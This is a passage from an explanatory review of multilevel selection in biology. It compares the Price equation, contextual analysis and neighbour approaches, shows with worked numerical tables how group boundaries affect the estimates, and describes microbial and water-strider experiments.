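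Frank (2012) accepts that the Price equation is only a mathematical equivalence, but argues that its value is abstract, because it gives theories of kin selection and path analysis a common foundation. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The Mirror of Physics*, similarly present it as the core of a general framework for evolutionary biology.

The Price equation describes only what happened, so a biologist who wants to divide evolutionary change between causes also needs a causal model to work out what would have happened otherwise. Okasha and Otsuka think the task is more like asking where the money in a purse came from than sorting it into coins and notes. Finding how much came from one source requires considering how much would be there if that source had paid nothing.

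Adding a causal model to the Price equation also makes prediction possible. If a parent's trait affects both its fitness and its offspring's trait, and no other cause links fitness to the offspring's trait, the Price equation leads to the breeder's equation, which multiplies the strength of selection by the trait's heritability to predict the change in the trait's mean over one generation. Unlike the Price equation, the breeder's equation is almost never exactly right in a finite population, and it can fail badly if the model is wrong. Van Veelen's objection therefore holds for the Price equation alone, but not for the Price equation combined with a causal model that could be false.

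### Screening off

In 1982 the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a criterion based on probabilities. A factor A screens off a factor B from an outcome E if

P(E | A and B) = P(E | A) ≠ P(E | B)

A screens off B from an outcome if, once we know A, learning B does not change the probability of the outcome, but once we know B, learning A still does. Brandon's main example was an organism's phenotype (its observable traits), which screens off its genes from its reproductive success. If poor soil stunts a plant that has genes for tallness, the plant reproduces like a short one.

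The next table applies the definition to the survival of deer in two herds with the same members as groups A and B.

| Probability of survival | Only own trait matters | Only the herd matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier in A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Non-carrier in A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Carrier in B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Non-carrier in B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Any carrier | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
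| Any non-carrier | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Any member of A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Any member of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

When only a deer's own trait affects its survival, a carrier has a 0.8 chance of surviving in either herd, so the trait screens off the herd, and b2 is zero in contextual analysis. When only the herd affects survival, the herd screens off the deer's own trait, and b1 is zero. When both affect survival, neither screens off the other, so the criterion does not identify a level. Altruism is an example of this last case, because the altruist's own trait harms it and its companions' traits help it.

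Under Brandon's full criterion, selection acts on groups if groups differ in reproduction and their traits screen off the traits of units at every other level from the groups' own reproductive success. A group's mean trait, Z, cannot meet this condition because its members' traits fully determine it. Let m be the complete list of the members' traits and W the group's reproductive success. Since Z can be calculated from m, P(W | Z and m) = P(W | m). If Z screened off m, P(W | Z and m) would also equal P(W | Z). Then P(W | m) would equal P(W | Z), but the definition of screening off requires them to differ. This problem does not arise for genes and phenotypes because genes alone do not determine a phenotype.

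A defender can compare the herd with one deer's trait, as the table does, instead of with the complete list. But screening off can identify a nearer cause of survival without identifying the level of selection. Suppose herd A has many sentinels, which warn 80 per cent of its members when a lion comes, and herd B has few, which warn 40 per cent. A deer survives with probability 0.9 if it gets a warning and 0.3 if it does not, so survival is 78 per cent in A and 54 per cent in B. Whether a deer gets a warning screens off its herd from its survival, because a warned deer has the same chance of surviving in either herd, and so does an unwarned one. Getting a warning is a fact about an individual, so the criterion seems to indicate individual selection, even though the herds' sentinels caused the difference in survival.

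### How causal graphs work

A causal graph represents each measured quantity as a point and draws an arrow from one point to another if the first directly affects the second. The sentinels are the start of a chain:

sentinels in the herd → warning → survival

The graph shows both the nearer cause and the more distant one, so nobody has to choose between them.

Two quantities can also vary together because a third affects both, which is called confounding. Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait, which requires only that the trait be associated with higher fitness, from selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait cause the higher fitness. Among the deer whose strong hearts went with long legs, the strong hearts caused the higher fitness, so there was selection of long legs but not selection for them.

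An intervention sets one quantity from outside and so breaks any arrows that normally lead into it. If a biologist lengthened a deer's legs with stilts that worked perfectly, its heart would stay the same, and so would its chance of survival. Observation alone can also fail to reveal a cause, because a cause that acts along two paths whose effects cancel may show no association with its outcome. This is called unfaithfulness. Okasha and Otsuka note that individual and group effects can cancel in this way and leave a between-group term of zero.

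Their own analysis of selection on a single level depends heavily on an assumption about confounding. Their graph has arrows from a parent's trait to the parent's fitness and to its offspring's trait. They allow for other causes that affect both fitness and the offspring's trait, such as a rich territory that lets a bird raise more young and larger ones, but then assume for simplicity that such causes contribute nothing. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that they should not set aside hidden common causes, which were part of the reason for their analysis. He also rejects their counterfactual account. The assumption is explicit, but any biologist who uses their formula on a wild population would have to defend it.

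### Three graphs and two interventions

If speed protects only the deer that has it, the graph has a single arrow:

own trait z → own fitness w

If the group's mean trait Z also affects fitness w, the graph has a second arrow, from Z to w. Okasha and Otsuka point out that both graphs can produce the same between-group covariance. For example, w = 1 + 2z and w = 1 + z + Z both give group A 10 offspring and group B 6, so the between-group term is 0.125 under both rules. Contextual analysis distinguishes them because b2 is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

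In soft selection, as in the two ponds that each feed 16 young, an animal's own trait and its companions' traits affect its share of the food, which in turn affects its fitness. The food supply alone determines how many young each pond produces, so a pond's composition has no effect on its total output. Contextual analysis detects the effect of companions on an individual's fitness, while the multilevel Price equation correctly shows that composition has no effect on total output.

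A biologist can reveal these arrows with two interventions. The first is to swap a carrier from group A with a carrier from group B. This gives both swapped animals new companions without changing their traits or either group's composition. The second is to replace a non-carrier in B with a carrier and count the young that B produces.

| Fitness rule | Offspring of the carrier moved from A to B | Total offspring of B after gaining a carrier |
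|---|---|---|
| Own trait only: w = 1 + 2z | 3, as before | 8 instead of 6 |
| Own trait and group: w = 1 + z + Z | 2.25 instead of 2.75 | 8 instead of 6 |
| Soft selection: w = 4 + 4z − 4Z | 7 instead of 5 | 16, as before |

The group coefficient b2 predicts the result of the swap. Since Z is 0.5 lower in B, the change is −0.5 × b2 in every row. The Price between-group slope, b1 + b2, predicts the change in the group's total output. Both methods can therefore describe real causal effects, but of different interventions. Biologists can use b2 to find out whether groups affect their members, and the between-group slope to find out whether a group's composition affects its productivity.

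Either prediction can fail if something else, such as the quality of the pasture, differs between the groups. The biologist should test the effect of companions by leaving the deer in its pasture and replacing the rest of its herd. To learn whether companions in the ponds matter by taking food or by attracting predators, the biologist would still need to block one of those processes, as Thies and Watson propose.

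In 2016 Okasha used causal graphs to argue that two formulas can give the same evolutionary change without describing its causes equally well, and Otsuka used them to build a causal foundation for evolutionary genetics. But groups do not fit easily into graphs designed for separate objects. Because the herd's mean trait, Z, is calculated from its members' traits, a biologist can change Z without changing one particular deer, but must change at least one deer in the herd. Anderson, in *Limits of Causal Modeling*, argues that applying the standard tools to multilevel selection can cause problems. He calls for new kinds of graphs and a revision of d-separation, the rule for working out from a graph which quantities should be statistically independent. Replacing Z with the average trait of the other members excludes a deer's own trait from its group average, but that trait still contributes to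 the averages used for its companions.

### Can levels be independent if groups are made of their members?

Bourrat asks how selection among groups and selection within them can conflict over altruism if groups are made of their members. Group properties supervene on the properties of members, so a group cannot change unless at least one member does. A similar argument in the philosophy of mind holds that if nerve impulses fully explain why someone raised a hand, a mental cause is redundant. Applied to evolution, the argument implies that selection on groups is nothing more than selection on individuals.

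Okasha replies that selection on groups depends on some process among the members, but not necessarily on selection among them. For example, a group's success could depend on how its members interact, even if they all had the same fitness.

Bourrat answers that fitness is a long-run property. If groups cannot grow beyond a certain size, a type of individual can keep multiplying only by filling more groups. Altruists therefore cannot take over a population while the groups they form die out. Species are a possible exception, since they have no fixed limit on how many members they can have. Bourrat concludes that levels of selection cannot be independent in a strong sense, but adds that Okasha's argument would have been valid if fitness were not a long-run property. The Price equation and contextual analysis both measure fitness over a single generation, so Bourrat's argument does not rule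 out selection within and between groups having opposite signs in that generation.

He therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that it should be possible to change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. He argues that neither method meets it, and offers an alternative that divides the trait itself:

z = α + γ

Here α is the trait an individual would have alone, and γ is the difference that living in the group makes. Individual selection is then Cov(w, α) and group selection is Cov(w, γ). Bourrat suggests woodlice as a possible application, since they resist drying out better in clusters than alone. He illustrates the method with two pairs of individuals:

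| Pair | Trait alone (α) | Effect of the pair (γ) | Trait (z) | Fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The covariance of fitness with α is 0.375 and with γ is 0.125, so a quarter of the selection is at the group level. Bourrat tests for independence by lowering the third individual's α from 1 to 0 while leaving it with two offspring. The slope of fitness on α falls from 1.2 to 0.6, but the slope on γ remains 2, so the method passes the test.

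However, it passes only because the individual keeps its two offspring when its trait falls. If the trait causes fitness, so that w still equals z, the individual now has one offspring, and the slope on γ falls from 2 to 1. The method also misses altruism. An animal that would call when it saw a predator even if it were alone has γ = 0, so all selection on calling counts as individual selection, however much the calls help its companions.

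Bourrat also considers dividing fitness, instead of the trait, into an individual's solitary output and the group's effect, much as Shelton and Michod do. This version can detect the benefit of an altruist's calls. It fails his test of whether the two levels are independent, because raising one individual's solitary output by one offspring changes the measured strength of group selection from 0.125 to 0.111. But the measure changes only because he divides each individual's fitness by the population mean, which the extra offspring raises from 2 to 2.25. Counted in actual offspring, the group slope is 0.25 before and after, so the two levels are independent. This version therefore seems the better of his two measures, as long as biologists can find out how many offspring individuals would produce alone.

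### Dividing credit when causes interact

Even a correct causal graph may not determine how much each cause contributes to an outcome. Suppose one herd has two sentinels that each save three young, and another has four that each save five. The second herd saves 20 young and the first saves 6, but the graph may not determine how much of the difference of 14 comes from having more sentinels and how much from each one saving more young.

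Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces many such divisions to one piece of algebra. If an outcome is the product of b and x, and both change, then

Δ(bx) = b Δx + x′ Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. With b as the number of young each sentinel saves and x as the number of sentinels, the extra sentinels account for 3 × 2 = 6 young and their greater skill for 4 × 2 = 8. But we could equally well use the new value of b and the old value of x, which would assign 5 × 2 = 10 to the extra sentinels and 2 × 2 = 4 to skill. The four young that change sides are the product of the two changes, and they depend on both.

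Frank shows that economists use the same formula to split a wage gap into differences in education and differences in what education earns, and that demographers use it to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. The algebra has no causal meaning until someone decides what to hold fixed. R. A. Fisher, for example, defined the effect of natural selection on mean fitness as the part of the change that comes from shifts in gene frequencies, with each gene's average effect on fitness held constant. Economists who study discrimination often care more about the other part, which comes from differences in the effects, such as how much education earns. Frank sees no way to settle whether isolating one force like this is useful or misleading, and thinks one should understand both views.

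Interactions also complicate the rule that a cause's contribution is the difference its removal would make. Among the ten monkeys, when one in six of every caller's young grows up silent, the total change is −0.25. By this rule, imperfect copying contributes −0.4 and differences in fitness contribute 0.125. These contributions sum to −0.275, not −0.25, because Okasha and Otsuka's method counts the interaction between selection and copying, −0.025, in both.

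The overlap can be much larger between levels of selection. *Multi-Level Selection in Biology* (Ellis 2013) describes animals that benefit from their herd's knowledge only if they are willing to learn, and models the benefit as the product of an individual trait and a group trait. If a sociable buffalo in an experienced herd leaves two extra offspring, removing either its sociability or the herd's experience would eliminate both of those offspring. By this rule, each cause is responsible for the whole benefit, and attributing half of it to group selection would have no basis in the biology.

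One response is to consider only very small changes. Glymour prefers to interpret the Price equation through partial derivatives, which measure how fast an outcome changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the number of sentinels and their skill both rise by 1 per cent, the interaction adds only 0.01 per cent, so the two contributions almost add up to the total. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* uses differentiation this way to split complicated models into additive parts, but notes that the parts have a causal meaning only when combined with a causal hypothesis. Real groups can also differ by large amounts, as A and B do when one has three times as many carriers as the other.

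Genes present the same difficulty. Queller (2020), in *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords and the causes of selection*, describes their effects as a knot of interactions that Fisher tried to cut in three ways. One of these, a gene's average excess in fitness, is not causal because it includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the gene. Fisher's average effect is a partial regression slope, like b1 and b2. Frank interprets it as the result of substituting one gene for another at random, averaged over the combinations of genes in that population. The same gene could have a different average effect in a population with other combinations, just as b1 can change when carriers move into different groups.

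Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, regards group selection as one causal scheme among several, with its own advantages and limitations. He thinks biologists rarely disagree about how evolution shapes traits and mostly disagree about how to divide the causes. When effects add up, the swap and the change in composition can show what individuals and groups contribute. When effects interact, a biologist can still report what each intervention would do. For example, adding two sentinels to the first herd would save six more young, improving the two it has would save four, and doing both would save 14.

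## How the choice of group boundaries changes the estimate

A biologist has to decide where each group ends before swapping two animals between groups or replacing one. Neither the multilevel Price equation nor contextual analysis determines these boundaries, because both take each individual's group label as given.

### The same parents in different groups

In the earlier example of eight individuals with w = 1 + 2z, the share of selection that the Price equation attributes to the between-group level depends on how they are grouped. There are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. One separates the types completely, and the equation then attributes all the selection to the between-group level. In 16 others, the types are split 3:1 within each group, and the between-group share is a quarter. In the remaining 18, both groups are evenly mixed, and the share is zero.

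Contextual analysis correctly estimates the group coefficient, b2, as zero in the 3:1 divisions. It cannot estimate b2 in the sorted division, because each individual's own trait equals the group trait, or in the evenly mixed divisions, because Z is 0.5 for everyone.

The labels matter more when individuals affect those near them. Suppose eight plants grow in a circle, and each leaves two offspring if no plant makes extra nectar. A carrier makes extra nectar and so has one fewer offspring itself, but the nectar attracts bees that also visit the plants on either side, giving each of them two more offspring.

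| Plant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait (z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carriers next to it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitness (w) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Carriers leave 16 of the 28 offspring, so the covariance of fitness and trait is 0.25. The circle has no natural boundaries, but a biologist could cut it into two groups of four adjacent plants:

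| First group | Carriers in the two groups | Between-group term | Within-group term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants 1 to 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plants 2 to 5 | 3 and 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Plants 3 to 6 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Moving the boundaries by two plants changes the result from entirely group selection to entirely individual selection. Contextual analysis can estimate b2 only for the middle row, where it gives b1 = 0.33 and b2 = 2.67. The positive b1 makes carriers seem to have more offspring than non-carriers in the same group, although making nectar reduces every carrier's offspring by one.

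### What makes a group real

David Sloan Wilson defines trait groups by whose traits affect whose fitness, which replaces arbitrary boundaries with a biological criterion. The same animals can therefore belong to different groups for different traits. An alarm call might help every animal within earshot, while a disease spreads only among those that share a burrow.

Wilson distinguished discrete trait groups from continuous ones, in which each individual interacts with its own neighbours and no boundary separates one set of neighbours from the next. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, argues that the continuous kind should not count as groups. In his view, multilevel selection requires a population that divides, at least approximately, into non-overlapping sets.

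His argument concerns the relation "x's fitness is affected by y's character". In a population of separate groups, this relation is transitive: if Ann affects Ben and Ben affects Carl, then Ann affects Carl. It also holds in both directions and between each individual and itself. A relation with all three properties sorts individuals into separate sets. In the circle of plants, the relation is not transitive, because plant 1 affects plant 2 and plant 2 affects plant 3, but plant 1 does not affect plant 3. If we instead group all plants linked by a chain of effects, the whole circle becomes one group, with no others to compete against.

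A defender of continuous groups might instead make every individual the centre of its own group. Godfrey-Smith considers this for a square grid in which each individual interacts with its four nearest neighbours. Each individual then belongs to five cross-shaped groups, so its offspring count five times. In the four groups centred on its neighbours, three of the four individuals that affect it are outside the group. He knew of nobody who had calculated selection between and within such groups.

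In the circle of plants, each group consists of a plant and its two neighbours, so there are eight groups and every plant belongs to three. The between-group term is 0.25 and the within-group term is zero. The sum is correct because every plant counts equally often, but the zero misleadingly suggests that carriers lose nothing relative to their companions. In the group of plants 8, 1 and 2, for instance, plant 2 does best only because it also gets help from plant 3, which is outside the group.

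This supports Godfrey-Smith's view that the Price terms do not describe competition between groups in such a population. The spread of nectar-making can still be explained, because Godfrey-Smith attributes strong altruism to correlated interaction, meaning that altruists tend to have altruists as neighbours, and this can happen without group boundaries. Maynard Smith used the same distinction in 1976 to argue that kin selection is not always a form of group selection.

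Many real populations fall between separate groups and a continuous grid. Biologists often record a social network for them, which shows how much time each pair of animals spends together. They can treat clusters in the network as groups, or they can average the traits of each animal's partners, weighted by time. If callers score 1 and silent monkeys score 0, a monkey that spends three quarters of its grooming time with a caller and the rest with a silent monkey has a social environment of 0.75.

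A network shows only which animals meet, and animals that meet often do not necessarily affect each other's fitness. *Assortment and the analysis of natural selection on social traits* uses data and simulations to show that some measures of whether similar animals associate are unsuitable for studying selection, and that the scale of measurement affects how to detect and interpret non-random association. In a single group of two carriers and two non-carriers that mix freely, carriers make up one third of a carrier's companions but two thirds of a non-carrier's. A biologist who expected equal proportions would wrongly conclude that carriers avoid one another.

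### Averaging the neighbours without the individual

Leonard Nunney's neighbour approach, which dates from 1985, suits populations without boundaries because it needs only a list of each individual's neighbours. The regression is

w = a + d1 z + d2 X + e

where X is the average trait of the neighbours, leaving out the individual itself. For the plants it gives w = 2 − z + 4X, which correctly shows that nectar costs its maker one offspring. Cov(X, z) is 0.125, so the individual part of the change is −1 × 0.25 = −0.25 and the neighbour part is 4 × 0.125 = +0.5. Nobody had to cut the circle.

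In separate groups of n members, the coefficients convert exactly to those of contextual analysis. The group mean combines the individual's own trait with those of its n − 1 companions:

Z = [z + (n − 1)X] / n, so X = (nZ − z) / (n − 1)

Substituting this expression for X into the regression gives

w = a + [d1 − d2/(n − 1)] z + [n d2/(n − 1)] Z + e

The square brackets contain b1 and b2. Solving for the neighbour coefficients gives

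d1 = b1 + b2/n and d2 = b2 (n − 1)/n

The b2/n in the first formula is the benefit an individual gets from raising its own group's average. For the ten monkeys, b1 is −3, b2 is 10 and n is 5, so d1 is −1 and d2 is 8. This means that the caller loses 1 from a call and the four others gain a total of 8. Lehtonen gives the same conversion but notes that it requires groups of equal size.

The two regressions lead to the same conclusion about whether companions affect fitness, because b2 and d2 always have the same sign or are both zero. But they can lead to different conclusions about whether the trait lowers its bearer's fitness, as they did in the original eight-member example.

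They also divide the evolutionary change differently. Contextual analysis assigns b2 Var(Z) to the group, and the neighbour approach assigns d2 Cov(X, z) to the neighbours. Working out the covariance from the formula for X shows that

d2 Cov(X, z) = b2 Var(Z) − b2 Var(z)/n

For the monkeys, contextual analysis gives a group part of 0.9 and an individual part of −0.75, while the neighbour approach gives 0.4 and −0.25. Both pairs add up to 0.15. In groups formed at random from a large population, Var(Z) is on average Var(z)/n, so the group part is zero in the neighbour approach and the two methods differ by the entire group part from contextual analysis. The difference is a smaller fraction of that part when members of a group resemble one another.

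The neighbour approach therefore seems better for deciding whether a trait is altruistic. The group mean is more natural for studying how members are affected by something they share and all help to produce, such as the warmth of a huddle.

### Neighbourhoods of different sizes

A biologist who uses the neighbour approach still has to decide how near a plant must be to count as a neighbour. Suppose the biologist does not know that nectar helps only the adjacent plants and tries three distances:

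| Neighbours on each side | Own-trait slope (d1) | Neighbour slope (d2) | Individual part | Neighbour part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | no estimate | +0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows both predict every plant's fitness exactly, even though a carrier two places away has no effect. We therefore cannot tell from the data how far the benefit reaches. With three neighbours on each side, every plant has exactly three carriers among its six neighbours, so X no longer varies. That leaves only the plant's own trait in the regression, and nectar then appears to benefit the plant that makes it.

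Irregular populations rarely give such clean results, but the causes of error are the same. A radius that is too small leaves out individuals that matter, while one that is too large includes individuals that don't. As the radius grows, the neighbourhood averages become nearly the same. Geographers have long faced this problem with district data, and call it the modifiable areal unit problem. For example, the relationship between income and illness can change when they merge small districts or move borders without changing the districts' size.

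Field biologists often have to draw group boundaries themselves. In *Multilevel Selection in Natural Populations of Impatiens capensis*, Stevens and colleagues (1995) applied contextual analysis to jewelweed, a wildflower that grows in large patches. They measured plants within circles 25 centimetres in radius.

In *Multilevel and sex-specific selection on competitive traits in North American red squirrels*, Fisher, Boutin and colleagues compared several definitions of the group in the same animals. They measured selection on the growth rate and birth date of young squirrels within litters, within neighbourhoods extending 130 metres from the nest (the range at which squirrels can hear one another), and within whole study areas. Selection was typically strongest within neighbourhoods, where young did best if they grew faster and were born earlier than those in nearby litters. Selection on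 growth rate was also apparent within litters and study areas. A study of litters alone could have detected selection on growth rate but not the advantage of an early birth date, because littermates share a birth date.

Changing the scale can also change what a biologist is measuring. Laiolo and Obeso (2012), in *Multilevel Selection and Neighbourhood Effects from Individual to Metapopulation*, studied the songs of Dupont's larks in Spain. Within populations, males lived longest if their neighbours had song repertoires of intermediate size. Among 19 populations, growth was fastest where the birds had complex songs and the nearest population had simple ones. The first result is about how long 32 males lived and the second is about how fast populations grew, so neighbourhood size alone does not explain the difference.

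#### Measuring traits relative to the group

The scale on which biologists standardize a trait also matters, as the marmot study *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* points out. It measures each animal's social position relative to its own group in a given year, but compares each group with all other groups over 19 years.

The choice of individual variable can change the meaning of a group coefficient. If a biologist replaces z with z − Z, the individual's difference from its group's average, the regression takes the form that Thies and Watson associate with the Price equation, and the slope for Z becomes b1 + b2 instead of b2. For the fleet deer, the slope is 2 instead of 0 because it again includes the cross-level by-product. The marmot study used features of the group's network instead of averages, so this formula does not apply to it directly, but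 a similar problem could arise if those features vary with the members' average trait.

### Checks on the choice of groups

The simplest precaution is to define the groups before measuring fitness, using a criterion that does not depend on the result, such as how far an alarm call carries. Otherwise a biologist could try every way of dividing the circle of plants and report the one that gives the most group selection. Waiting until after selection to define the groups can also distort the measurement of a group's trait. If predators have already eaten most of the slow deer in a herd, the survivors' average speed is higher than the herd average that affected their chances of survival.

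When there is no obvious group boundary, biologists can report the results for several, including those that show no group effect. If the estimates differ greatly, they need independent evidence of how far individuals affect one another, for example from an experiment that removes neighbours at different distances.

Shuffling the group labels shows how large an estimate arbitrary groups could produce. The biologist keeps each individual's trait and fitness together, repeatedly reassigns individuals to groups at random, and recalculates the between-group term each time. The results form a null distribution, the range of values expected if group membership made no difference.

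In the original eight-member example, the between-group term of 0.4375 is the largest that any of the 35 possible divisions gives, so randomly assigned group labels would match it about 3 per cent of the time. With w = 1 + 2z and a 3:1 division, the observed term of 0.125 is unremarkable, because 17 of the 35 divisions give a term at least as large.

But this test can be significant without any group effect. If the individuals with w = 1 + 2z live in sorted groups, their between-group term of 0.5 is also the largest of the 35 values. A significant result is therefore evidence that similar individuals live together, but not that they affect one another.

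To test for a group effect, the biologist can swap individuals between groups only if they have the same trait value, so that each group keeps its composition, and then recalculate b2. The original example has 16 such arrangements, and the observed b2 of 8 is the highest, which would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. With w = 1 + 2z and a 3:1 division, b2 is zero in every arrangement. Sorted groups have no individuals of the same type to swap, so the test gives no result, and neither does the regression.

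A biologist who chose the radius that gave the strongest effect must repeat that search in every shuffle, because the largest of several chance results tends to be larger than a single chance result. Even then, a significant result does not identify the cause, since a difference in pasture between the groups could also produce it.

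## Laboratory populations in which individual and group effects conflict

In the laboratory, biologists decide where groups end before an experiment begins. Bacteria in one well of a plastic plate share the same liquid, and nothing passes to the next well. The researcher also decides how many carriers of the trait each group starts with, makes several groups of each composition, and gives them all the same food and temperature. If groups with more carriers then leave more descendants, differences in food or temperature cannot be the reason.

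*Microbial Primer* describes a standard test for traits that burden a cell but help those around it. Researchers compare two strains that are genetically identical except that only one releases a useful substance. If making the substance burdens the producer and other cells share the benefit, producers should grow better than non-producers when the strains live apart, but worse when they live together.

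### Bacteria that share a signal

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli* so that individual and group effects conflict. Producers constantly make a signal molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Non-producers respond to the signal but do not make it. Producers also make a green fluorescent protein, which let the researchers count the two types.

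When each strain grew alone in the antibiotic, non-producers grew more slowly than producers. The non-producers grew faster when the researchers added liquid in which producers had lived, even after filtering the producers out. This shows that non-producers benefit from what producers release.

The researchers then mixed the strains in twelve proportions, from no producers to all producers. They let the mixtures grow without the antibiotic, diluted them a hundredfold into liquid that contained it, and waited 12 to 13 hours. In 21 trials, non-producers grew faster than producers in every mixture, which the researchers attribute to the cost of making the signal and the fluorescent protein. But cultures that began with a higher proportion of producers grew larger (correlation 0.988).

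To measure the overall change, they combined equal volumes of the ten cultures that contained both strains. In the 19 trials where they did this, the producers' overall share rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Producers gained share overall while losing it within groups, as the carriers did in groups A and B. Leaving out the two pure cultures made an overall gain harder to obtain, because producers grow well in a pure culture and have no non-producers to lose share to.

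### Renewing the differences between groups

Mixing the cultures also removes the differences between groups that produced the gain. If the researchers had divided the combined population into new groups of a million cells, every group would have had almost the same share of producers, so no group would have outgrown the others and producers would have declined in all of them. Keeping the old groups apart would not have helped producers for long either, as the later generations of groups A and B showed.

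Chuang and colleagues renewed the differences by starting each group from very few cells. They diluted an equal mixture of the two strains so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few cells, with the exact number left to chance. Such numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which also gives the expected variation among wells:

| Average founders per well | Empty wells | Occupied wells with only one type | Chance that two cells share a founder |
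|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 9% | 46% | 0.51 |
| 4.8 | 0.8% | 17% | 0.27 |
| 19.2 | almost none | almost none | 0.06 |
| 200 | none | none | 0.005 |

With 200 founders per well, about 95 per cent of wells start with between 43 and 57 per cent producers. With an average of 2.4, nearly a quarter of the occupied wells contain only producers, where they help one another and no non-producers benefit. In the experiment, the founders multiplied without the antibiotic. The researchers then exposed their descendants to it for 12 hours and combined the wells. The overall proportion of producers rose when the average number of founders per well was small enough.

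The researchers then repeated the cycle five times, beginning with 10 per cent producers and using an average of two to three founders per well. After the fifth round, more than 95 per cent of the cells were producers.

This is consistent with Hamilton's result that a trait with a net cost to its bearer cannot spread in groups that form at random, because his model assumes that the individuals that help one another are themselves a random sample. In the wells, only their ancestors are. Each founder multiplies before the antibiotic arrives, so a producer's companions include many of its own relatives. The last column of the table gives estimates of Hamilton's F, the correlation between two members of a group, assuming that founders multiply equally. With 2.4 founders, F is about one half instead of zero.

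### When the benefit runs out

The outcome also depends on how long the cultures grow. Chuang and colleagues point out that if they grow to their maximum size, a culture that began with 20 per cent producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80 per cent. The groups then contribute equally, as the two ponds did, and only the producers' losses within groups remain.

Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, followed this process in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. This species naturally releases pyoverdine, an iron-capturing molecule that any nearby cell can use. The researchers altered one strain to make pyoverdine constantly and compared it with a strain that could not make it. Producing pyoverdine lowered the growth rate by 3 to 10 per cent.

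Researchers put about 10,000 cells in each of 96 wells with little available iron, and rolled dice to decide the share of pyoverdine producers in each well. Producers began at about a third of all cells, rose to about half during growth, dropped to about a fifth, and then settled between 20 and 30 per cent. Pyoverdine does not break down, and above a certain concentration, more of it no longer speeds growth. Wells with few producers therefore caught up while those with many ran out of resources.

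In this experiment, selection between groups outweighed selection within them up to the peak, but producers' share of the whole population fell over the full period of growth. The result depends on when the researcher counts the cells, so a report of group selection in a growing population has to state that time.

Becker and colleagues could not test whether repeated regrouping would rescue the producers, because when only a few cells start a well, many die from lack of iron before enough pyoverdine accumulates. The team suggests that first letting the cells grow with enough iron might solve this problem. In the *E. coli* experiment, the cells grew without the antibiotic before each exposure to it. The experiment's success over five rounds may therefore have depended on a period of safe growth that bacteria colonizing a new place in nature would not always get.

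A benefit can last longer if it gives a group access to more resources. De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases a lubricant that lets a colony spread over a surface and reach new food. In their simulations of 48-hour competitions, producers of the lubricant could win, whereas producers of a substance that only sped up growth lost overall, however closely related the members of each group were.

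The researchers used a strain that they could force to make the lubricant, measured its growth in different mixtures, and put the results into the multilevel Price equation. Producers lost to non-producers in every mixture, and once they made up half of a colony, adding more of them brought little benefit. Producers could replace non-producers completely only if relatedness was very high, above 0.84, which corresponds to an average of 0.65 founding cells per colony. At that average, about half of the possible sites would receive no cells.

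The natural strain makes the lubricant only when it has carbon to spare, and it did slightly better than non-producers even in mixed colonies, so individual and group effects did not conflict. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found a similar dependence on conditions for pyoverdine in the same species. Non-producers spread to high frequency when carbon was scarce, but not when phosphorus was scarce, because making pyoverdine uses carbon but diverts no phosphorus from growth. A researcher's choice of strain and food can therefore determine whether individual and group effects conflict.

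### Aggressive males in isolated pools

In streams, female water striders leave aggressive males. Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, prevented this by putting water striders in separate pools. They collected 136 adults, watched them for 15 minutes on each of four days, and scored each male's aggression by how often he lunged at or jumped on others and attempted to mate.

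They then selected 30 males and 30 females that were actively mating and put five of each in each of six pools. The average aggression score was between 3.8 and 5.0 in three pools and between 7.1 and 12.0 in the other three. Every pool had the same mixture of females that had mated often before and females that had mated rarely. The second stage lasted three weeks.

The researchers calculated a pool's fitness by multiplying the number of eggs by the fraction that hatched and the fraction of young that survived. A male's fitness was his share of the matings in his pool multiplied by the pool's fitness. Because the researchers did not identify the fathers, they assumed that each mating produced the same number of offspring.

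The less aggressive pools produced an estimated 102 adults in total, compared with 32 in the more aggressive pools. The direction of this difference seems more certain than its size. Females laid 1,058 eggs in the less aggressive pools and 1,069 in the more aggressive pools, from which 844 and 607 young hatched. To estimate survival, the researchers added 135 young from earlier matings to each set of three pools, and only 20 and 11 survived. They also adjusted the egg counts to be equal across pools, because females differ in fertility.

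#### Selection within and between the pools

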